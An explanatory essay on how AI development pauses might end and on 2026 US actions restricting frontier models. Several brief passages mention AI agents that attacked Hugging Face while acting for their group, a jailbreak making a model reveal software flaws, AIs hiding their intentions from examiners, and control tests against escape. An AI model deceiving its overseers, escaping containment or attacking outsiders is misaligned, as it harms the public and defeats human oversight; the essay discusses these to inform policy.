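How severe a pause is depends largely on its exit condition, the stated condition under which it ends. Stopping frontier training for three months would inconvenience a few companies, while stopping it permanently would deprive everyone of whatever better AI might safely do, even though both pauses forbid the same thing while they last. A six-month delay before a company publishes a model's weights ends on a known day. Proposals to stop building more capable models are often vaguer about what would end the pause, although the exit condition matters more for them.

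Some people who want to slow AI don't want a pause. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his version, companies would keep developing models but take long enough to make each one safe. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" for any control over when AIs above a given level get built, which can include a full stop. People who support pacing can therefore disagree about whether training should continue at all.

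### Four exit conditions

| Exit condition | Who or what ends the pause | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | The calendar, unless governments extend the pause | The date arrives before the danger has passed |
| A safety standard | Whoever judges the evidence | Nobody can meet the standard |
| Restraint only while rivals hold back | The least cautious rival | The pause ends just as a race begins |
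| None (a permanent ban) | Nobody | Enforcement fails, or becomes oppressive |

The best-known proposal for a pause of a stated length is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In that time they were to agree on shared protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The leading laboratories did not stop. If they had, and six months had passed without such protocols, the letter's supporters would have had the same reason to extend the pause as they had to start it. An end date works as a limiting principle only if the reason for the pause no longer applies by then. That may be true when software makers need a few weeks to repair known flaws, but nobody knows how long it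 will take to learn to make advanced AI safe.

A short pause may also achieve very little. Lifland reports an estimate that delaying a pretraining run, the first main stage of training, by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days if other research continued. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. A pause can also end sooner than intended. Holden Karnofsky, in *We're Not Ready* (2023), guessed that a pause would do more harm than good if it relied on unevenly enforced executive orders that the next administration was likely to overturn, and did nothing about chips or algorithms.

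The AI Futures Project prefers a safety standard. Its main goal, according to Lifland, is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar condition, which they think could take decades to meet. Tens of thousands of people went further in late 2025, signing a statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support.

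A safety standard ties the end of the pause to the reason for it, so it is a limiting principle in the strict sense. But it limits how long the pause lasts only if somebody can meet the standard. Public support is a separate condition, because voters might oppose a perfectly safe AI that would take their jobs.

### Pausing only while rivals do

Companies have an obvious reason to make their restraint depend on their competitors. Anthropic, for example, has promised to wait if all its close competitors have made a strong case for safety. Lifland's plan for the United States also takes account of rivals. Its immediate pause is meant partly to show China that the country is serious about negotiating a slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

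Such a condition looks fragile, since one rival can end the pause for everybody. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith gives an example in which it could still hold. The risk of human extinction is 50% if a country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if both go slowly. Suppose that the country would win a race, and that it values a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 40, a shared one at 70, and extinction at zero.

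| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The country rushes | 50 | 50 |
| The country holds back | 16 | 63 |

The country should rush if its rival rushes and hold back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. But the result depends on the country's beliefs and values. If it valued a shared future at less than about 56, or thought the danger of extinction was negligible, it would rush whatever its rival did. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a country might not even want an agreement.

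The pause in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958 is a precedent. It ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union resumed testing, although nobody had shown that fallout was harmless. A pause that depends on rivals' cooperation won't burden a country for long after they stop cooperating, but that limit applies whether or not the danger has passed.

### The AI 2040 plan

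The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines a safety standard with a rough deadline. Its six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, present a scenario of what they think governments should do, which is not what they expect to happen. The United States and China make an agreement in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the main steps:

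1. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect.
2. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount.
3. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling when AIs are about as capable as the greatest human experts. These AIs work on safety, along with most other problems, inside data centres designed so that they can't escape.
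4. Once people are "very certain" that the AIs are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intend, governments give them the final say over such things as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make policy.

People would lose much less from this pause than from stopping AI in 2026, because they could use the paused AIs to cure diseases and run much of the economy. The calculation that counts every year of delay as a year of preventable deaths would then apply only to deaths that superintelligence could prevent and the paused AIs could not.

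The plan also includes reasons not to pause too long. The agreement might collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after about two years. Each country might secretly keep about 1.5% of its chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of that size could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Training also gets cheaper, and nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might happen in the meantime. So the two countries should finish what they want to do within a decade or two. This limit comes from the same concern as the pause itself, because a pause that outlasted its enforcement would give the lead to whoever had cheated.

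The standard and the deadline could conflict, however. Suppose that by 2045 hidden projects have almost caught up and nobody is very certain that the AIs are aligned. Governments would have to accept less certainty or enforce the agreement more strictly. In an online discussion of the plan, its authors said that Plan S, a longer shutdown that would aim for more than 25 years, "might even be better". One commenter wanted to punish researchers for sharing their discoveries. According to the AI Futures Project's announcement page, an author replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that restricting speech is generally bad. The author was still open to it if the political will appeared and somebody found a way to reduce the harm. Critics of the lead-time argument could fairly cite this reply, because political will is not a principle that limits restrictions.

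Some people will find the end of this pause more alarming than the pause itself, since it ends with machines in charge of nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten's reason for putting them in charge is that people are the ones who break treaties and start wars. But after such a handover, an error in judging whether the standard had been met could be irreversible, which is a good argument for setting the standard high and expecting the pause to last.

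### Matthew Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett (who is not the Peter Barnett of the MIRI treaty) argued in 2023 that even a pause meant to be temporary might never end. The argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* has roughly five steps:

1. Some moratoria on technology end quickly, while others become permanent.
2. An AI pause could easily become indefinite.
3. As training gets cheaper, more people and countries become able to break the pause, and whoever does so could become enormously rich.
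4. Keeping the pause going therefore takes ever stricter enforcement everywhere, including against research.
5. A pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

Matthew Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. The range applies to the pause itself, not to a police state, which would come only if governments kept the restrictions going long enough.

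Some pauses have ended, while other restrictions have lasted or led to permanent ones. Biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another) soon after they had agreed on safety rules for different kinds of experiment. The American pause on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, lasted from 2014 to 2017. Bans on human cloning remain, and Germany's three-month shutdown of its older nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident of 2011 became part of a complete exit from nuclear power.

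In these cases, a moratorium can end when its supporters object to a danger that better procedures can reduce, but it tends to stay when many of them object to the technology itself. Many opponents of cloning would still oppose it if it were medically safe, and a large part of the German public had wanted to close the country's reactors long before Fukushima. An AI pause would probably attract both kinds of supporter. Matthew Barnett expected people who feared for their jobs to keep it going whatever safety researchers found. That is plausible, although a handful of chosen examples can't show how likely it is. One of them, the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, also fits poorly. Barnett lists it among those that became permanent, but it had collapsed before the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, and that treaty left underground tests legal.

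Ending a pause may also get harder the longer it lasts. Chips and ideas accumulate during it, so capabilities could jump very quickly once developers are free to use them. Governments that foresee the jump have a reason to wait longer, and waiting makes the jump bigger. A ceiling that governments raise gradually, as in the AI 2040 plan, would reduce this problem.

The third step relies on falling costs. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a worldwide ban made computing hardware eleven times as expensive, a decline at that rate would return prices to their earlier level in seven to ten years, and better algorithms would shorten the delay further. But a ban severe enough to raise prices elevenfold would probably also slow progress in making chips, which depends on a few companies that need customers. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that a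 pause weakens over time than of how quickly it does so.

Matthew Barnett uses tax havens to show how hard enforcement would be. Most governments would like to get rid of them, yet they survive because the countries that host them gain so much, and a country that developed advanced AI alone would gain far more. The comparison leaves out how much more other countries would have at stake. Governments can live with losing some tax revenue, but they might not accept a neighbour building something they thought could kill everyone. Trying to stop that neighbour could lead to war, a possibility Barnett also mentions.

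The usual reply to the last step is that states would abandon the pause before they accepted tyranny, so a pause that needs a police state will end. Matthew Barnett had allowed for this, and wrote that one can read the argument as showing either that an indefinite pause is infeasible or that it would be terrible. Both readings count against campaigning for an indefinite pause, but they have very different consequences for the dispute about limits. If the pause is infeasible, the worst outcome may be ten years of delay followed by a return to the race. That delay might still be useful, and Barnett was undecided about whether a brief pause would be good.

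The reply assumes that somebody will get to make a clear choice between the pause and freedom. Governments would more likely face a series of small decisions, such as whether to lower the limit on cluster size or inspect another hundred laboratories, and the officials making them would already have the surveillance powers. It is reasonable to think that democracies would stop well short of Bostrom's freedom tags, but less clear that every government would, or that all of them would give up the powers afterwards.

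Matthew Barnett agreed that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe was clearly imminent, but in 2023 he found the arguments for catastrophe too abstract to justify such a state. He thought that GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult, and that developers would probably train AIs to be selfless and kind. Since July 2026 there has been firmer evidence about how real systems behave. Amodei describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as sacrificing themselves for the success of their group. Apparently AIs can be selfless and still harm outsiders. The incident weakens Barnett's reasons for optimism without showing that a catastrophe is imminent.

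### Halting and approving

Carlsmith distinguishes two jobs that an institution in charge of a pause might have: red-lighting, which means halting further progress, and green-lighting, which means approving the next step once it is safe enough. A treaty that only halts progress is much simpler, but it provides no workable way to end the pause. Carlsmith allows that such a treaty may still be worth having if the danger is extreme. He would prefer a system in which the restraints stay in place and developers have to show that each new level of capability is safe, with a realistic way to do so.

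Within one country, approval is fairly easy to organise. A company gives a regulator its argument that its next model will be safe, including any trade secrets, and the regulator keeps those secrets from competitors. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft this way without building any. Carlsmith thinks governments can reasonably ask at least as much of a company that might kill everyone as they ask of airlines.

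Rival countries may have no neutral regulator to turn to. Suppose the United States asks an international body to approve a new model. Inspectors can't judge the safety argument without seeing how the model was built, and some of them may work for China. If the methods leak, China gains commercial secrets, and any hidden project can use the methods too, which shortens the time before somebody breaks the pause. The leading country would give up part of its lead in return for permission to continue.

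The AI 2040 plan would avoid this problem by making nearly all AI research public. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that developers would be open about "everything but the model weights". Inspectors would then have few secrets to leak, and outsiders could check the companies' safety claims. But the people running hidden chips could read the same research. The plan evidently assumes that enough of the chips can be found for this not to matter for a decade or so. Carlsmith doubts that national security officials in the leading country would accept such openness, and suggests that AI systems might eventually help to check a safety argument without revealing its contents.

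Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power, which also stems from the lack of a neutral regulator. A national regulator can halt or allow development without owning any advanced AI. An international arrangement might merge all development into one project, or rely on one country with overwhelming military strength to enforce the rules on others. Either would give the same party the power to approve AI and the power to use it. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency, and using sunset clauses. He notes that a race could also concentrate power, perhaps in a single company.

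Critics who want a pause to include conditions for ending it are asking for an institution that they have good reason to fear. A treaty that only halts AI development needs inspectors who can count chips. Ending a pause safely also requires someone with the power to decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world, and when. Courts and legislatures can restrain a national regulator with that power, but nothing comparable restrains a body controlled by the two strongest countries.

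Carlsmith nevertheless thinks opponents of restraint often avoid the central question. Many of them admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if it slows AI down. Someone who admits this and still rejects all significant restraint is in effect saying that in those scenarios "our plan is to die".

This is a good reply to anyone who rejects restraint on principle. It supports what Carlsmith calls building the brakes, which means preparing the ability to slow AI in case stronger evidence shows that slowing is necessary. It is a much weaker argument for any particular pause, because a supporter of Bostrom's freedom tags could say the same about the scenarios in which only the tags would save us. Carlsmith accepts that restraint can also make things worse, and that a specific measure may do more harm than good even while a serious risk from AI remains.

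### What evidence could end a pause

If a law ends a pause only once developers prove their systems are safe, the pause may last much longer than intended. The danger that most worries many supporters of a pause is an AI that hides its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Matthew Barnett did not see how anyone could prove that a system is not doing this. He doubted that developers could meet such a standard within decades, or even centuries, without a breakthrough in understanding what goes on inside AI systems. If he is right, a temporary pause would become indefinite without anyone deciding that it should.

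Standards lower than proof are possible, such as "high confidence" or a jury's "beyond a reasonable doubt", but somebody has to say what they mean for a machine. Carlsmith objects to very high standards, such as a formal proof or near-unanimous agreement, because waiting also has risks. The average person has about a 0.75% chance of dying in a given year, and Carlsmith puts humanity's yearly risk of an existential catastrophe that doesn't involve AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for several years, though maybe not for decades.

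In a hypothetical example, superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes a quarter of the remaining risk each year. The best time to end a pause on building it then depends on the rule used to decide.

| Rule for ending the pause | Length of the pause | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Another year would remove less than 0.75 points (counting the deaths of people now alive) | 7 years | 2.7% |
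| Another year would remove less than 0.1 points (counting only humanity's survival) | 14 years | 0.4% |
| The risk is below one in a million | 43 years | 0.0001% |

The first two rules are limiting principles because they always give a finite pause. But if safety research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, and both rules require ending the pause at once, with the risk still at 20%. Few supporters of a pause will like this result, which follows from the assumption that people will build superintelligence eventually. Someone who finds the result absurd has to reject that assumption or find another use for the time.

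Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose another use for a pause, which is to enhance human intelligence and let the enhanced researchers try to solve the problem, because they doubt that researchers of present human intelligence can. Carlsmith expects this to take well over a decade if it relies on biology, since scientists would have to develop the enhancements, create the enhanced people and wait for them to do the work. Copying human brains into computers might be faster, but fewer than 500 people currently work directly on that. A pause with this exit condition would have to last so long that enforcing it would become very difficult.

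All the rules in the table assume that somebody can measure the remaining risk, including the risk from hidden intentions. Astral Codex Ten's account of the AI 2040 plan includes an idea that might help, which is to rely on control instead of trust. Developers would have to show only that an AI couldn't escape or do serious damage even if it wanted to, which security experts can test by trying to break out themselves. This standard is much easier to meet, but it wouldn't work for a true superintelligence, so it could justify the early steps out of a pause but not the last one.

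The plan's other idea is to create misaligned AIs on purpose, under tight security, and study them. Governments could turn this into a condition for ending a pause. One team would secretly train, say, 300 models to deceive, and a second team would have to find them among many honest ones. If the second team found all 300, it could be 95% confident of missing fewer than 1% of similar models. Deception that arises by itself may be harder to find than deception somebody planted, but developers could at least pass such a test.

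The evidence will probably still be mixed when the time comes to decide, so what happens by default matters at least as much as the standard. Uncertainty prolongs the pause if developers carry the burden of proof, but it can end the pause if the law has a sunset clause. A legislature could combine the two by putting the burden of proof on developers for the first few years and then requiring the government to give evidence for each extension. People who think extinction is likely will dislike the second stage, and it is hard to see how they could accept any automatic end to a pause while the danger they fear remained.

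### The case for never ending it

Some people would accept a pause that never ends, or one that outlasts everyone now alive. Matthew Barnett cites several philosophers who have considered very long delays. Toby Ord has argued for a "long reflection" before humanity takes irreversible steps such as building AI as generally capable as people, and William MacAskill suggested that it might last a million years. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. If a civilisation can last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay takes up 1% of that time.

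None of these is strictly an argument for a permanent ban, because each assumes that humanity will eventually go ahead. Matthew Barnett points out that Bostrom's calculation also depends on several questionable assumptions. It treats people now alive as replaceable, gives the distant future as much weight as the present, and assumes that a civilisation's value grows in proportion to its resources. It also assumes that the civilisation after the delay would be as good as the one we might build now. Someone who thinks human values are fragile enough for AI to ruin should also worry about what millions of years of cultural change would do to them.

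A permanent ban needs a different argument, namely that no amount of safety research would make superintelligence worth having. The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes close to this. In Carlsmith's summary, he proposes that people give up on AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability, and instead build "tool AI", which would do what people ask without pursuing goals of its own. If tools could provide most of the benefits, there would be little reason to accept the danger of anything more. Such a ban would be limited in scope but not in time, so medical software and translation programs would stay legal.

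Carlsmith suspects that people would have to give up more than Aguirre hopes, and thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, because permanently losing its main benefits could itself be catastrophic. People who would be content with a world of good tools can reasonably disagree. Carlsmith's more practical objection is that a ban probably couldn't be made permanent. Enforcement would have to work forever, against every government and eventually against anyone with a computer, and a single failure would end the ban. If people had stopped safety research because they never expected to need it, they would then face superintelligence knowing no more about controlling it than when the ban began.

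## Whether limits hold once governments act

Even if a law specifies exactly when a pause ends, a later government can extend it. Every limit that proponents offer has this problem, because the people applying it in ten years may not be those who argued for it. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) argued that a first measure can lead to a worse one even where a principled distinction separates them, because other voters, judges and legislators may not draw the line there. A proponent of AI testing can therefore have an excellent reason for stopping at testing and still help to bring about a licensing regime.

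### How a first measure can lead to a second

Volokh uses "slippery slope" for any case in which a measure A, which you might like, makes others materially more likely to adopt a measure B, which you oppose. His main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| How A makes B likelier | Gun registration and confiscation | A possible equivalent in AI |
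|---|---|---|
| B becomes cheaper | The register tells police which houses to search | A register of chips tells inspectors which buildings to visit |
| Attitudes change | People come to see owning a gun as a privilege | People come to see releasing a model as something that needs permission |
| Small changes pass unnoticed | Voters are too busy to fight each minor rule | A waiting period grows by a few weeks at a time |
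| Supporters gain momentum | A victory helps them win over legislators | The backers of a testing law return with a licensing bill |
| Opponents lose strength | Fewer people buy guns, so fewer vote to keep them | Small developers give up, so fewer companies resist the next rule |

Volokh finds only the cost mechanism fairly plausible for guns. This mechanism has a legal version, in which a gun register gives police the grounds they need for a search.

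Slippery slopes are unlikely if voters are fully rational, have unlimited time for politics and hold single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter has one favourite level of restriction and likes other levels less the further they are from it. If most such voters oppose licensing today, they will still oppose it after a testing law passes. But real preferences often have more than one peak, and then a fall in the cost of licensing can change the outcome even if no voter's preferences change.

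Suppose some legislators think that licensing frontier models would bring benefits worth $5 billion. It would cost $4 billion in laboratories and staff and $3 billion in delayed products, so they vote against it. Their colleagues then pass a voluntary review, which needs the same laboratories and staff but brings only $1 billion of the benefits. Our legislators vote against that too, as a waste of money. Once the government has spent the $4 billion, however, moving from review to licensing costs another $3 billion and brings another $4 billion, so the legislators who opposed both measures now support the stricter one. (They like the middle option least, which is what gives their preferences two peaks.)

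Some people support a first step because they expect it to change attitudes. Volokh, in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total gun ban and called the ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic". Krauthammer wrote that its real justification was to "desensitize the public" in preparation for confiscation. The AI Futures Project also says openly that it wants moderate restrictions now partly to set a precedent. Volokh thinks it can be rational to be suspicious of small proposals from groups known to want large ones, although people usually dismiss such suspicion as an attack on motives.

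If enough people fear that A will lead to B, they may block A even though nearly everybody thinks A is worthwhile. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, and something like it seems to have happened in Washington in May 2026.

The White House was then planning an executive order that would ask developers for access to their models three months before release, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. President Trump dropped the plan. Lawfare reported that one reason was the fear that a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing regime, slow American AI and give China the lead. A source explained the decision by saying that Trump "just hates regulation". The fear of licensing had some basis, since Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested licensing AI models the way the government approves medicines. The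 industry and other parts of the White House objected to his suggestion, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

### What the American government did in the summer of 2026

Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. The government took three more steps over the next six weeks, and their official texts are often narrower than press accounts of them.

| Date and step | What the text permitted or required | Danger it named |
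|---|---|---|
| 2 June, executive order | Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get a model | Advanced hacking abilities |
| 12 June, Commerce Department letter | Anthropic needs a licence to let any foreign national use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models | Use by foreign military intelligence, without details |
| 30 June, withdrawal | Anthropic no longer needs the licence | Diversion of the models to the wrong users, which Commerce had evaluated again |
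| 14 July, Gold Eagle | Companies and agencies pool what they know about software flaws and coordinate repairs | Cyberattacks, especially on critical infrastructure |

The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses a secret trigger. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order has no expiry date, but it appears to set a firm limit, because nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

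This limit only stops officials from using that section of the order to create a licence. Another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The Commerce Department acted under export laws, using a private "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This letter was unprecedented in its breadth, covering every foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier.

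The officially stated danger was espionage. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter relied on a regulation about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but did not say what those countries might do with the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), however, says the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one.

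Either way, the government was not relying on the lead-time argument, because the reported weakness already existed and officials could in principle have measured how dangerous it was. Anthropic did measure it, and says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same flaws. All eight older models it listed, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is correct, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and the government had taken a model away from hundreds of millions of people to prevent something they could do with other models.

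Anthropic also objected that the standard had no limit, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. If one such jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. Critics usually make the same complaint about the lead-time argument, but this restriction had a quite different justification.

On 26 June, Commerce let a list of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew the controls altogether, ending an order that had lasted 18 days. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised, with no end date, to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside official evaluators, and computing power for their tests.

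OpenAI first launched its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and called the release the first American launch of a frontier model under a government-managed access list. The administration approved the wider release on 8 July.

### Gold Eagle and the charge of licensing

The White House's announcement of Gold Eagle (2026) describes a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and does not mention access to models. The law firm K&L Gates reads it the same way in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). However, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said Anthropic and OpenAI would now need government approval for the partners who get early access to their models. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of this. A White House official replied that the government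 does not "provide approvals for AI releases".

Both statements could be true, although The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) treats them as contradictory. The government could approve a list of partners without approving a release, and the June order had already provided for it to "collaborate" with developers in choosing trusted partners. On the published evidence, Gold Eagle is a cybersecurity programme. Any power over the partner lists more likely comes from the June order and from the companies' memory of what happened to Anthropic.

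The voluntary framework that the June order called for was ready in early August, but the White House did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. The framework would also limit access to a model by the developer's own employees during the 30-day review.

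Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licence, although no single step created one. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in Lawfare in October, uses the same phrase. Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center, wrote both articles, so they represent one person's judgement. Others have reached the same conclusion separately, including a senior AI executive whom Politico quoted anonymously.

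The label "licence" seems fair for June and July. A licence is permission that the government can refuse, and OpenAI waited for permission to launch widely after seeing what could happen to a company without it. The arrangement since August is harder to classify, because the public doesn't know the rules and no developer has tested what happens if it declines to take part.

### Whether one step led to the next

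In six weeks, the United States went from a voluntary review to what many observers call licensing, as opponents of the abandoned May order had feared. But a sequence of steps is a slippery slope in Volokh's sense only if the earlier steps made the later ones more likely.

There is little sign that the executive order of 2 June made the export order of 12 June easier to issue, since Commerce relied on a 2018 law and the new framework did not yet exist. The older practice of sending private letters about chips is a more likely first step, because it gave officials an existing tool that took effect overnight. Just Security says such letters often precede broader public restrictions.

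The export order very probably made later steps easier. After it, the government could get OpenAI to limit a launch just by asking, without finding a legal basis or defending one in court. Threats of this kind aren't in the table of mechanisms, but they work in much the same way as reducing the effort that later steps require.

The administration's attitude certainly changed. In May 2025 it announced that it was repealing an export rule on chips and model weights, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". By June 2026 it was treating a chat with a model as a possible export. The models themselves may have caused the change. Anthropic had announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and officials who took that seriously had a reason for each later step whether or not they had taken the one before. The same events would be expected if each step had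 led to the next, so the sequence cannot show which explanation is right.

The other three mechanisms fit poorly. Nobody could have overlooked an order that shut down two leading models worldwide. Supporters of restriction gained little momentum from it, at least at first. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Commerce within a week to ask what "principled distinctions, if any" it was drawing between models, as the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) records. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, wrote in July, "This is how you lose the AI race." Opponents of restriction don't seem to have weakened either, since Nvidia, Microsoft and many other companies publicly urged policymakers that month to avoid broad limits on open models.

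Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. However, the government also held back OpenAI's model two weeks later, though with a request instead of an order. The suspicion may be wrong, but it is hard to refute because the order stated no specific danger. If politics was the motive, the episode mainly shows what an official can do with powers that exist for safety, and it is weak evidence of where safety arguments lead.

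The June events give critics of the lead-time argument less support than they might seem to. An administration that disliked regulation used an old law to impose a severe restriction in response to a reported present weakness. A promise by the argument's proponents to stop at testing would not have prevented this. The episode does support the political version of the critics' charge, which concerns how officials use power.

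### The bills in Congress

Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. Several of the bills would replace improvised orders with law.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

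A Senate draft went further in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would create a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others), give the federal government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The AI Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The Center for American Progress also mentions the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the issues that the June events raised.

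Overriding state laws sets a kind of upper limit on restrictions. Without an override, a developer might face a federal testing rule and fifty state rules on top of it. But the limit binds only the states, and Congress could tighten its own rule the following year. The three-year expiry date in the Great American AI Act applies to this protection for developers, so the states could regulate again if Congress did nothing further.

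These bills also suggest that the clumsy use of power in June may have created demand for a proper version of it. Anthropic protested against the order but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process. The Center for American Progress, which accuses Trump of overreach, thinks Congress may need to give presidents a clear power to restrict models temporarily. Critics of restriction could call such a law a step down a slippery slope. It may still leave developers freer than they were in June, since officials already had the power and a statute could attach conditions to its use.

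### Restrictions that shrank

Other cases went the opposite way.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on very large training runs, among other things. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a June 2026 executive order contains some similar tasks, so part of the policy returned after about sixteen months. The Center for American Progress considers Biden's rules for companies small compared with what Trump has since assembled.

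California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to arrange outside audits and build in a way to shut the models down, and it would have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it targeted models for their size and cost regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure and incident reports but contains none of those three rules. A critic can reasonably answer that California had no such law in 2024 and now has one that legislators could build on.

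Until the 1990s, the American government treated strong encryption software much like weapons, and companies could generally export only versions with short, 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found one such key in three and a half hours with a network of ordinary workstations. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors with stronger products, and programmers were challenging the export rules in court as restrictions on speech. The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000.

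Kapoor and Narayanan expect cheaper technology to force governments to tighten their controls. In the encryption case, cheaper computing did make the old limit useless, but the government responded by giving up on control, as it largely has with open-weight models. A powerful industry pressed it to do so, and no disaster had created pressure for tighter controls.

The 2025 repeal of the chip and model-weight rule is the fourth case here of a restriction that shrank or failed. These cases refute the claim that restrictions always grow, but they are almost no evidence of how often restrictions grow. Even if half of all restrictions eventually grew, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of four picked at random did. These four were also not picked at random, because people found them by looking for restrictions that shrank. It is also hard to decide which cases count, since Biden's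 order looked like a clear case of shrinkage in 2025 and looks much less like one now.

An election ended the 2023 order and the chip rule, a governor's veto stopped SB 1047, and companies, programmers and new technology weakened the encryption controls. None of these four measures shrank because its supporters reached a limit in their own argument. This suggests that limits depend less on the reasons for a restriction than on whether its opponents can challenge it.

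### Published criteria

Someone who wants to challenge a restriction first has to know what the rule is. If officials keep a threshold secret, they can move it without anybody noticing, and a company they refuse cannot show that they approved a similar model the month before. Officials have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn which abilities matter. But these reasons do not apply to the level of danger that triggers a restriction, the official who decides, or the conditions for lifting the restriction. The four House members asked for those conditions in June.

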